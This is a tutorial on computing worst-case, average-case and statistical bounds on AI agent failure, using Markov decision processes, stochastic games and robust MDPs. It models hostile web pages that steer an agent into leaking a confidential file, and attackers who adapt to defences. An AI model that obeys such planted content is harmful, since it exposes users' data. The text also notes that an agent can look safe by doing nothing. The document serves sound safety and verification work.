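# Bounding the failure probability of AI agents when tools and environments are nondeterministic, hostile or unknown

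## Agent loops, tools and what a failure bound claims

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. In the agent loop, the model reads a request, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending a payment, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or something stops it. A tool is anything outside the model that the loop calls and whose output it reads, such as a search service, a file store or a payment interface.

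Some tool calls are irreversible. Nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has a copy, so people who deploy agents want to know how likely such an outcome is before a task starts. An analyst can rarely give the exact probability, but can sometimes give a failure bound, a statement that the agent will fail with probability at most some number.

Every bound on an agent's failure probability rests on assumptions about its tools. A calculator always returns the same answer for the same input, but a payment service sometimes times out, a web page may have changed since yesterday, and an attacker may have written the text that the agent is about to read. Mathematics that works for the payment service's timeouts can give a badly wrong bound when there is an attacker, and this is much of what makes the subject difficult.

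### One turn of the loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write the loop in symbols. At round r the agent has a state Sᵣ, which holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools, and facts about the environment such as files and the clock. From that state the language model generates text Yᵣ. Ordinary software parses the text into an action Aᵣ, the tool returns an observation Oᵣ, and the software folds all of it into the next state:

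Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

The observation depends on both the action and the state of the environment at that moment, so the same action can return different results at different times. Small differences also grow as the agent runs. In the tutorial's example of a customer-support agent, a few different tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) turn a call that looks up an order into one that escalates the case to a human, and the rest of the run follows from that call.

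The recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run is its trace. To speak of failure, an analyst also has to name the unsafe set, meaning the states that count as failure, and usually a horizon, the number of steps that the bound covers. With U for the unsafe set and T for the horizon, the failure probability is

Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T).

Baheri and Wei (2026) use this quantity in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They define a state as unsafe if a harmful, irreversible call has already happened, and they treat unsafe states as absorbing, meaning that a run never leaves one after entering it. This fits harms such as a deleted database. A run that fails at step 3 therefore counts as a failure even if it behaves perfectly afterwards.

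### Uncertainty inside the language model and outside it

The language model also contributes randomness. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a component called the decoder draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the decoder always takes the most likely one. Even at temperature zero, deployed agents are generally not repeatable. One reason, which Hydari and Iqbal explain, is that a provider's servers process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch can alter the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

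*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten separate evaluations of each agent, and results still varied at temperature zero. For one agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, the reported variance rose from 0.7% at temperature 0.6 to 1.2% at zero. For another, built on DeepSWE-preview, the share of tasks solved fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at zero. Setting the temperature to zero can therefore change how often an agent fails without making the outcome of any one run certain.

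All other variation between runs comes from the environment: timeouts, partial updates, data that change between two reads, and hostile content. Researchers can remove this variation in a laboratory. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs must come from the language model. Deployed agents don't have such a controlled environment, and fixing the decoder's random seed doesn't stop a database row from changing.

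A probability describes some of these sources better than others. The decoder draws from a distribution, and an operator can measure how often timeouts occur, though that frequency may drift with load. Hostile content is harder to describe with a probability. A web page can carry instructions addressed to any agent that reads it, and its author can try many wordings, keep the one that works, and place it where agents are likely to look. Last month's frequency of such pages is of little use for predicting next month's, because the author can respond to any defence adopted on the basis of that frequency.

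### When a tool acts and the agent cannot tell

Even without an attacker, a tool's reply can fail to reflect what the tool did. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if its response faithfully reports the change it made to the world, so that each action visibly succeeds or fails. Many real services are not atomic. Mansoor and colleagues list four ways in which what happened on the server (the effect channel) can differ from what the agent sees (the response channel). They then built a simulated environment that injects each fault with a set probability, at three levels of severity.

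| Failure | What happens | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server may complete the action, but the reply never reaches the agent | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Delayed visibility | The change has happened, but a read still returns the old data | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Partial success | Only some effects of a compound action occur, perhaps under a success code | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
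| Stale conflict | Another process has changed the data since the agent last looked, and the action fails | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Two versions of an agent performed two office tasks, with 25 runs of each version per task and fault level. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite at temperature zero. The baseline version retried a failed call without checking anything. The other first checked whether the intended change had already happened, and retried only if it had not.

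The invoice task shows why the unsafe set must be defined carefully. In 25 runs at the high fault level, the baseline agent left the records in the required final state 96% of the time, but it also produced duplicate side effects in 76% of the runs. Its failure rate is therefore 4% if failure means a wrong final record, and at least 76% if failure also includes writing something twice. Checking before retrying cut the share of runs with duplicates to 20%. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the check can itself read stale data, so it could not be expected to remove every duplicate. The samples are small, and the fall in duplicates is statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six combinations of task and fault level.

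Whether a fault persists matters as much as how often it occurs. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry clears a timeout half of the time, but a refused permission, a missing file, a corrupted output or a partial success recurs on every attempt. If retries are independent, a timeout will outlast three of them one time in eight. A calculation that gives every call the same independent chance of failure would treat both kinds of fault alike and be far too optimistic about the persistent ones.

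### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

Two mathematical models are most often used to turn such descriptions into probabilities. The children's board game First Orchard illustrates both. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach Storm, a program that computes such probabilities. Players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. They start each turn by throwing a six-sided die. Four faces each indicate a fruit to pick, one moves the raven a step closer, and one shows a basket.

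Suppose first that the basket face meant "take a fruit from the fullest tree, apples first in a tie". From any position, each face of the die would then come up with probability 1/6 and lead to one definite next position. The game would be a Markov chain, a model in which every next step has a known probability that depends only on the current state, so the chance that the raven wins would be a single number.

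Under the real rules, the basket lets the player take any fruit, with no probabilities assigned to the options. The field calls this nondeterminism. The chance that the raven wins now depends on how the player chooses. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that leaves some choices open but gives known probabilities to the outcomes of each choice. A scheduler is a rule, such as "fullest tree first", that settles every open choice. Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP back into a Markov chain, which Volk and colleagues define as an MDP with one choice per state.

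In the analysis of agents, the tool usually takes the player's role, and the scheduler represents the tool's strategy. The full game has around 22,500 states, which a computer handles easily, but an agent has far too many possible transcripts to list. An analyst therefore needs an abstraction, a map from the detailed states of the real system to a finite set that a program can analyse. Baheri and Wei, for example, reduce the whole transcript to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory.

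### A web-reading agent and three kinds of bound

In a simple example, an agent reads one web page per iteration for 20 iterations while it has access to a confidential file. It leaks the file with probability 0.001 in an iteration where the page is ordinary, and 0.05 where the page is hostile, meaning written to make agents misbehave. These invented probabilities are the same at every iteration, whatever the agent has read before. The unsafe set contains every state in which the file has leaked, and the horizon is 20 iterations. The example is an MDP because the set-up gives no frequency for hostile pages, which leaves the kind of page that comes next as an open choice.

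Under a worst-case bound on this loop, the agent leaks the file within 20 iterations with probability at most ε, whichever pages arrive and in whatever order. The bound holds for every scheduler that the model allows, so it doesn't require an estimate of how common hostile pages are. However, the model must include every kind of page that can occur. If the model omits a third kind that causes a leak with probability 0.2, the bound doesn't apply to an agent that encounters it.

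Under an average-case bound, if each page is hostile with probability h, independently of the others, the agent leaks the file within 20 iterations with probability at most ε. When hostile pages are rare, this bound can be much smaller than the worst-case one. But it depends on an assumed distribution, which somebody has to state and which an attacker has no reason to follow. The rates that Mansoor and colleagues report are average-case figures because they depend on the fault probabilities in the table. A service that timed out mainly on payments could produce quite different rates.

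A statistical bound has this form: *on the evidence of n recorded runs, and with 95% confidence, the probability of a leak in a run under the same conditions is at most ε.* The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples. If many analysts each collected their own n runs and applied the same method, at least 95% of them would get a limit above the true probability. Small samples give weak limits. At the low fault level, Mansoor and colleagues saw no duplicates in 25 runs of the checking agent on either task. If the runs are independent, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to about 11% for each task.

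One bound can combine these forms. Baheri and Wei estimate transition probabilities from logs with a stated confidence, then take the worst case over every choice the language model could make with a filter on the agent's actions in place. They assume that tools respond with fixed but unknown probabilities, and they exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. A worst-case bound is hard to interpret without knowing whose choices it covers, and this one covers any language model but not every possible web page.

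### Where the question comes from

In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (October 2025, revised January 2026), Koohestani, Li and colleagues ask, in the form used here, how likely an agent is to enter an unsafe region and how to bound that probability when the environment is nondeterministic. In one of their examples, a flight-booking agent, the unsafe event is a booking that the user never confirmed. They supply a formal model and the query to run on it, and they assume throughout that tools are "nondeterministic but computable", meaning that some algorithm could produce what a tool returns.

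Few others had stated safety in this way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe agent behaviour. It covers 38 studies, drawn from a search of six databases in May 2026. Thirteen relied on temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, such as "the agent never reads customer data before it has authenticated". In the usual forms of temporal logic, such a rule either holds or fails, so it cannot express a failure probability below 0.01. Only one of the 38 studies, *ProbGuard* (2025), had a probabilistic grounding. It treats the agent and its environment as a system that moves at random between states, and uses recorded traces to warn of problems before they occur.

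The true count is somewhat higher. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September, they found ten earlier papers that the first search should have caught, including AgentGuard, a system that learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Newer work includes Baheri and Wei's, published in October, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), from June. The June paper deals with monitors whose judgements are uncertain, for instance about whether a file contains personal data. It warns that standard methods treating such uncertainties as independent can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains several tools.

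## Known chances and open choices

For the web-reading agent, the chance of a leak from each kind of page is known, but the kind of page that arrives is an open choice. An analyst can close that choice by assuming a frequency. If 1% of pages are hostile, independently of one another, the chance of a leak in one iteration is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149

and the chance of a leak at some point in 20 iterations is 1 − 0.99851²⁰, or about 2.9%. The same formula gives the totals for runs with only ordinary or only hostile pages.

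| Pages that arrive | Leak probability per iteration | Leak probability over 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.001 | 2.0% |
| 1% hostile, at random | 0.00149 | 2.9% |
| All hostile | 0.05 | 64.2% |

If the operator will accept a risk of 5%, the agent passes on the assumption that 1% of pages are hostile, and it would still pass if that share rose to about 3.2%. That approval does not hold against someone who controls the pages, because they could send a hostile page every time, making the risk more than twenty times the calculated figure. The worst-case figure of 64.2%, however, is still a valid upper bound if pages arrive at random, whatever the rate, because the true risk is then an average over the possible sequences of pages, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

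*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on these models by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives several reasons to leave a choice open. The system may interact with components whose behaviour is unknown, as when an agent reads a stranger's web page. Several processes may run at once in an unpredictable order, as when two agents edit one database. Part of the system may also be too complicated to model in detail, as a payment service often is. Of these examples, only the web page involves someone who might want the agent to fail, but the mathematics is the same for all three.

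### Schedulers and the two extremes

The scheduler that settles an MDP's open choices is, in its most general form, a function that takes the history of the run so far and returns either one of the actions available in the current state or a probability distribution over them. It is also called an adversary, a strategy or a policy.

Let Pr(U; σ) be the probability that a run enters the unsafe set U when the scheduler σ settles every choice. The two quantities of interest are

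Pmax = sup over all σ of Pr(U; σ)

Pmin = inf over all σ of Pr(U; σ)

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that the probability under any scheduler never exceeds, and the infimum, inf, is the largest number that it never falls below. A worst-case bound of ε is the claim that Pmax ≤ ε. In PRISM, a program similar to Storm, the query is `Pmax=? [ F "error" ]`, where F means "eventually". According to the PRISM manual page *Adversaries*, the program can also generate a scheduler that attains the maximum, so the analyst can see which choices produce the highest probability of error.

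The gap between the extremes measures how much the open choices matter. Volk and colleagues compute that a game of First Orchard lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, whatever strategy the player follows. Anyone estimating only the game's length could therefore ignore strategy. For the web-reading agent, the extremes are 2.0% and 64.2%.

### Computing the worst case one iteration at a time

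Even this small example has more than a million (2²⁰) possible sequences of pages. A method that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman avoids listing them.

Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability, over all schedulers, that a run starting in state s enters U within n steps. If s is already in U, then Vₙ(s) = 1 for every n. If s is outside U and no steps remain, then V₀(s) = 0. In every other case the scheduler picks an action a, and the run moves to some next state s′ with the known probability P(s′ | s, a). From there n − 1 steps remain, and the worst possible continuation has probability Vₙ₋₁(s′), by the definition of V. Averaging over the next states gives the value of action a, and the worst case is the action with the largest value:

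Vₙ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Replacing max with min gives the best case.

In the running example, only one state outside U matters, the one in which the file is still safe. Write vₙ for its value with n iterations to go. Then v₀ = 0 and

vₙ = max{0.001 + 0.999·vₙ₋₁, 0.05 + 0.95·vₙ₋₁}

The value of each option is the chance of a leak on this page plus the chance of surviving this page and leaking later. The hostile option's value is larger by 0.049·(1 − vₙ₋₁), which is positive as long as a later leak is not certain, so the worst scheduler sends a hostile page every time. This gives vₙ = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so the first three values are 0.05, 0.0975 and 0.1426, and v₂₀ is 64.2%.

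In other models the worst choice depends on how much time is left. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that can attempt a task in a risky way or a safe way. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to the start for another attempt. The risky procedure is better if there is time for only one attempt. With time for two, trying the safe procedure first and then, if needed, the risky one raises the chance of success to 0.6. With unlimited time, repeating the safe procedure raises it to 0.75. Similarly, for an attacker who wants a leak, a blatant attack that the agent's operator would notice may be the best choice near the end of a task but a poor one at the beginning.

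### Loops with no fixed length

Some agents run until they finish, without a fixed limit on the number of steps. Letting n grow without limit turns the recursion into a set of equations in which the same unknowns stand on both sides. V(s) is 1 for states in U and 0 for states from which no scheduler can reach U. For all other states,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

If the web-reading agent never stopped, the probability of a leak would be 1 whichever pages arrived, because even a 0.001 chance per iteration eventually produces a leak. Suppose instead that after each iteration without a leak, the agent finishes its task with probability 0.1. In the worst case, each iteration leaks with probability 0.05, so the probability v of a leak before the agent finishes satisfies v = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × v. This gives v = 0.05/0.145, or about 34.5%.

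These equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the web server can also stall by returning a "try again later" message that changes nothing. Stalling has the value v because the agent is back where it started, so the equation becomes v = max{v, 0.05 + 0.855·v} (the ordinary page is omitted because its value is never the maximum). Every number from 34.5% to 100% satisfies this equation. The smallest is the right answer because a server that stalls forever never causes a leak. Forejt and colleagues give the general rule that the maximum probabilities are the least solution.

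The usual way to compute that solution is value iteration, in which a program repeats the bounded recursion until the values hardly change. The values approach the true ones from below, so stopping early understates the worst case and makes the agent look safer than it is. In one of Forejt and colleagues' calculations, the program stopped once no value changed by more than 0.001, but the result was still 0.0015 short of the true 0.75. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that this problem also affects practical benchmarks.

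One remedy is to run a second calculation downward from 1, so that the true value always lies between the two. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this method and explains that both calculations converge on the true value only if the model has no region, apart from its final states, in which a scheduler can keep the run forever. The stalling server creates such a region, so the upper calculation would stay at 1 however long it ran. An analyst has to find and remove such regions first.

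### Why the worst scheduler needs no memory

A tool's responses could depend on earlier steps or on chance. For example, a page's author might send ordinary pages until the agent opened a particular file, or might toss a coin each time to decide what to send. In a finite MDP whose state the scheduler can see in full, neither memory nor randomness raises the maximum probability of reaching U.

A fixed table with one action for each state is enough to produce the worst case, because the past affects the future only through the current state. Suppose that a scheduler acts differently after two histories that end in the same state. One of the two continuations is at least as dangerous as the other, so the scheduler loses nothing by using it after both histories. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a random mixture of two actions has a value between theirs. When the horizon is unbounded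 and actions tie, the table has to use one that makes progress toward U. In the stalling example, stalling and sending a hostile page both have the value 34.5%, but a server that stalls every time never obtains the file.

A finite MDP has only finitely many such tables, so one of them attains the supremum. Their number grows exponentially with the number of states, but *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) restates the standard result that a computer can find the maximum without checking every table, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

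So an attacker who adapts to the whole transcript is no more dangerous to an agent than one who follows a fixed table, provided the state contains everything that affects the probabilities. If reading one hostile page makes the agent more likely to obey the next, the state has to record that the agent has read one. With a fixed horizon, the state also has to include the number of steps left, as the choice between the risky and safe procedures shows.

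The result applies only to the plain question of whether a run reaches U. *noDice* (2026) notes that maximising a conditional probability, such as the chance of a leak among runs in which the agent finishes its task, sometimes requires a scheduler with memory. The result also assumes that the scheduler has full visibility. A web page's author usually can't see the agent's state, and different rules apply to schedulers with limited information.

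### Whose choices are open

An MDP does not specify who makes its open choices, and analysts use the same mathematics for different questions. In planning, the agent makes the choices and the analyst looks for its best strategy. Volk and colleagues treat First Orchard this way, where the best play wins with probability 0.63. In verification, the analyst assigns the choices to the tool and looks for the strategy that does the most damage.

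Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. An analyst who loaded the running example into planning software and asked for the lowest achievable risk would get 2.0%, because the software would select an ordinary page in every iteration, even though a real agent can't decide whether a page is hostile.

If both the agent and the tool have open choices, the model is a stochastic game. Writing π for the agent's strategy, the quantity to compute is

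inf over π of sup over σ of Pr(U; π, σ)

which is the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee against every strategy of the tool. Suppose the agent can open each page in a restricted mode. This lowers the leak probability for a hostile page from 0.05 to 0.01, but the extra steps raise it for an ordinary page from 0.001 to 0.002. Hostile pages are the worst case in either mode, so the agent should use the restricted mode every time, and the guaranteed risk over 20 iterations is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. An agent whose designer had planned only for ordinary pages would choose the normal mode and be exposed to the full 64.2%.

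Programs exist for such games. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) extend PRISM-games, a relative of PRISM, to handle uncertain transition probabilities in games where the players move at the same time.

### A Markov chain or an MDP for an agent's tools

Koohestani and colleagues build the distinction between chances and choices into their model of an agent. They take an agent whose own memory is bounded and abstract it to finitely many states. For each abstract state and perception (a tool output or user message, encoded as a symbol), the model specifies the possible pairs of next state and agent action. They treat the model as a Markov chain if the analyst can give one probability distribution over these pairs, and as an MDP if the tool's behaviour leaves several distributions possible. Each distribution includes the language model's randomness,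 so the open choices belong to the environment.

Strictly, a Markov chain also needs probabilities for what the agent perceives. If an outsider decides which page the agent reads, as in the running example, the model remains an MDP even when the analyst knows exactly how the agent responds to every possible page.

Koohestani and colleagues give three ways to read an MDP. The worst-case reading takes the supremum, which is 64.2% in the example. The best-case reading takes the infimum, 2.0%. If even this exceeds the tolerated risk, the design can be rejected, because no cooperative behaviour by the tool can make the risk acceptable. A strategy-restricted reading takes the worst case over only some of the schedulers. Suppose a filter lets the agent open at most three pages per task from unvetted sites, and vetted sites never serve hostile pages. Under the worst scheduler, the agent then receives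 three hostile pages and 17 ordinary ones, and the risk is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.999¹⁷, or 15.7%. That figure is valid only while the filter works and the vetting is right.

With several agents, the analyst faces the same decision about whose turn it is. The analyst can draw the next agent at random or leave the order open, as though an adversary picked it. Koohestani and colleagues warn that this choice affects the guarantee the analyst reports. A bound such as "at most 15.7%" means little unless the analyst also states the assumption about turn order.

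### Checking a language model's decisions with Storm

Koohestani and colleagues define this kind of calculation but do not run one. In the same month, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) ran such calculations on small open language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their program starts from an MDP of a task and describes the current state to the language model in a prompt. It reads an action from the reply, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. When no new states appear, the language model has chosen an action in every state reached, and the result is a Markov chain. Storm then computes the probability of failure.

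The experiments used three tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, and moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. In Taxi, it must reach a gas station before the fuel runs out. In Stock Market, it trades while trying to avoid bankruptcy. Reinforcement learning policies, which had learned each task by trial and error, were also checked for comparison.

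| Model | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral got a perfect score on Frozen Lake with a policy that could never reach the goal. The program found only four reachable states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. Always answering "up", which slides the agent back and forth along the top row forever, would produce exactly the number of states and transitions that Gross and colleagues report. An agent can achieve a low bound on the probability of an unsafe event by doing nothing, so the bound needs to be reported with a measure of task completion.

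In this study, the language model determines the agent's choices, and the environment's moves, such as slips on the ice, have known probabilities. This leaves no choices open to a hostile tool, so the system is a single Markov chain. Storm's answers are exact for that chain, but they are not worst cases over tool behaviour. To get a worst case, the analyst would have to leave some of the environment's moves open, for example by letting an adversary decide which way the agent slips.

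The method has other limits. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, and each prompt described only the current state. A deployed agent usually samples its answers and rereads a growing transcript. The method also needs a complete model of the environment and at least one call to the language model per reachable state. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

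The poor scores are out of date. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross asked two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write the weights of a small neural network that would then make the decisions. Storm computed the best probability any policy could achieve, which is 0.822 for reaching the goal on Frozen Lake. The networks reached the optimum in all 18 runs across three tasks.

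The same experiments show why accuracy on single decisions is a poor substitute for a failure bound. One requirement was that, before completing two jobs, a taxi should never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A wrong action in a single state is enough to cause this if every run passes through that state.

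### The case against worst-case figures

Many practitioners would find a worst-case figure of 64.2% useless. If hostile pages are rare, an operator who acted on that figure would switch off an agent that leaks in perhaps 3% of runs. The problem grows with the size of the model, because every detail the analyst leaves open gives the scheduler another way to cause harm, and the scheduler can combine these ways as no real service would. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that treating uncertainty as nondeterminism "can be conservative".

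This objection is right for some tools. Nobody times a payment service's failures to hurt a particular agent, and an operator with good records of those failures loses information by treating them as open choices. But when somebody writes pages to cause a leak, an average over past choices does not limit what that attacker can choose next. If an attacker picks one customer in a hundred and sends that customer's agent only hostile pages, while everyone else sees only ordinary ones, exactly 1% of all pages are hostile, as the average-case calculation assumed. The average risk across customers is then 2.6%, slightly below the predicted 2.9%, but the targeted customer's risk is 64.2%.

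Worst-case methods can also be less pessimistic than the running example suggests. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write short lists of rules for moving around a grid with a patrolling obstacle. A rule may allow several moves, and PRISM checks each draft of the list against the worst of them. If a draft fails, the language model is told where the worst case went wrong. One early draft had a worst-case probability of 0.187 of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, against a required 0.7, and the language model then ruled out moves that could slip into the obstacle's path. The finished lists met every requirement on about 90% of new maps.

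That is encouraging, but the open choices there belong to the agent, and the obstacle follows a fixed route. Arya and colleagues also narrow each list to a single preferred move per state before using it, so some of the success may come from removing open choices. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* bounds the probability that a tool-calling agent breaks a security policy. Its bounds hold for every possible correlation between uncertain judgements, and on standard benchmarks its method still balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. This worst case is also limited, because it covers those correlations rather than everything a hostile tool might do.

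Engineers can use even a discouraging worst case to set a target. To keep the web-reading agent's chance of a leak below 5% over 20 iterations, whatever pages arrive, they would have to cut the leak probability for a hostile page from 0.05 to about 0.0025. Making hostile pages rarer would lower the average chance of a leak, but the worst case would stay at 64.2% unless something enforced a limit on how many hostile pages the agent could read.

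## Probabilities known only within limits

The operator of the web-reading agent may not know how common hostile pages are and may still be able to rule out the worst. Suppose that each page is hostile with some probability h, and that h never exceeds 10%, whatever the agent has read so far. The chance of a leak in one iteration is then

(1 − h) × 0.001 + h × 0.05 = 0.001 + 0.049h

which is largest at h = 0.1, where it equals 0.0059. Over 20 iterations, the agent leaks the file with probability at most 1 − 0.9941²⁰, or about 11.2%. The bound was 2.9% when exactly 1% of pages were hostile, and 64.2% when the server could send anything.

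The limit on h has to hold at every step, and an average taken from a log doesn't establish that. If an attacker places exactly two hostile pages in every run of 20, hostile pages make up 10% of the log, but the risk is 1 − 0.95² × 0.999¹⁸, or 11.4%, slightly above the bound of 11.2%. To guarantee two hostile pages, the attacker must sometimes send one with a probability well above 10%, which breaks the limit. The bound would be justified if, for example, the agent drew each page at random from a list in which at most a tenth of the pages were hostile.

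### Interval and robust MDPs

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, defined a model for this kind of partial knowledge. It gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, so it describes a whole family of MDPs with the same states and actions. Most later work calls it an interval MDP. For every state s, action a and next state s′, the true probability p(s′) must satisfy

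ℓ(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′)

and the probabilities of all the next states must add up to 1.

A robust MDP is more general because its uncertainty set P(s, a) for each state and action can be any set of probability distributions over the next state. Researchers call the imagined opponent who picks a distribution from this set "nature". A fully open choice is an extreme case, because a scheduler that can choose at random between an ordinary and a hostile page can produce any h from 0 to 1.

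Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended Bellman's recursion to such models. They wrote it for rewards and costs. For the probability of entering the unsafe set within n steps, it becomes

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ sup over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

The outer maximum ranges over the tool's open choices, as before, and the inner supremum ranges over the unknown probabilities. If the agent chooses the action, a minimum replaces the outer maximum. In the running example, the supremum is always at h = 0.1, because a hostile page is the more dangerous kind at every step. This gives vₙ = 1 − 0.9941ⁿ and the 11.2% above.

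The inner step needs a short calculation when there are more than two possible next states. Suppose a payment call can have three results, and earlier rounds of the recursion have already produced the risk of failure from each.

| Result of the call | Limits on its probability | Risk from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly done | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Timed out | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
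| Confirmed | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), sets out the standard method for finding the worst case. The program first gives every result its lower limit, which leaves 0.28 of the probability to distribute. It then goes through the results from most to least dangerous, raising each toward its upper limit until nothing remains. "Partly done" gets another 0.13, "timed out" gets the last 0.15, and "confirmed" stays at its lower limit. The worst-case risk is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 9.7%. Using all three upper limits at once would overstate it at 10.8%, because those limits add up to 1.35 and probabilities must total 1.

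The ranking of states by danger can change from one round to the next, so Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, sort the states again in every round. They prove that the procedure converges to correct limits for the whole family of MDPs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines this procedure with calculations from below and from above as a safeguard, choosing the transition probabilities separately in each calculation. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for the uncertainty sets they recommend, handling the uncertainty increases the computation over N steps only by a factor of log(N/ε), where ε is the required accuracy.

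Nilim and El Ghaoui don't recommend intervals, because intervals can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and make the worst case too pessimistic. Given the records of past payments, each limit in the table may be plausible on its own, even if partial completions and timeouts are very unlikely to both be that common. Nilim and El Ghaoui instead use relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They admit only distributions within a set distance of the observed frequencies, which excludes the extreme combinations that intervals allow.

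Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also start from recorded behaviour. They build a region that contains the unknown probabilities with confidence 1 − β, then find the strategy with the best worst case over that region. The guarantee holds with confidence at least 1 − β, so a "worst-case" figure derived from data is still subject to sampling error.

A lower limit of zero needs care when the loop has no fixed length. An agent that retries a call until it succeeds will eventually finish if each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.001. But if the lower limit is 0, the probability could be 0 on every attempt, and the agent could retry forever. Suilen and colleagues therefore require, for the standard method, a positive lower limit on the probability of every possible transition.

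### One unknown rate, or a new one at every step

Suppose an agent copies a folder to a new location on a storage service and then deletes the original without checking that the copy exists. Each call either times out, with probability q, and has no effect, or succeeds. The user loses the folder if the copy times out and the deletion succeeds. The operator knows only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

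If q is the same for both calls and the timeouts are otherwise independent, the chance of losing the folder is q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5. If the rate can change between the calls, the worst case is a rate of 0.6 during the copy and 0.2 during the deletion, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This bound is almost twice the first, although the limits on q are the same. No single value of q can produce 0.48, because a higher timeout rate makes the copy more likely to time out but the deletion less likely to succeed.

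The robust recursion returns 0.48. It works backwards one state at a time, and in each state it uses the worst distribution, regardless of which ones it used elsewhere. This is valid if the set of possible models is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, so that the choice of distribution for one never restricts the choice for another. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity.

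Iyengar gives an example in which a rectangular model badly overstates a probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of blue and green. A rectangular model treats the two announcements as though they came from different urns. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, the worst case can combine 60 blue balls for the first announcement, so that the ball is certainly not green, with none for the second, so that a ball that isn't green must be red. The recursion therefore gives a worst-case probability of 1 for red.

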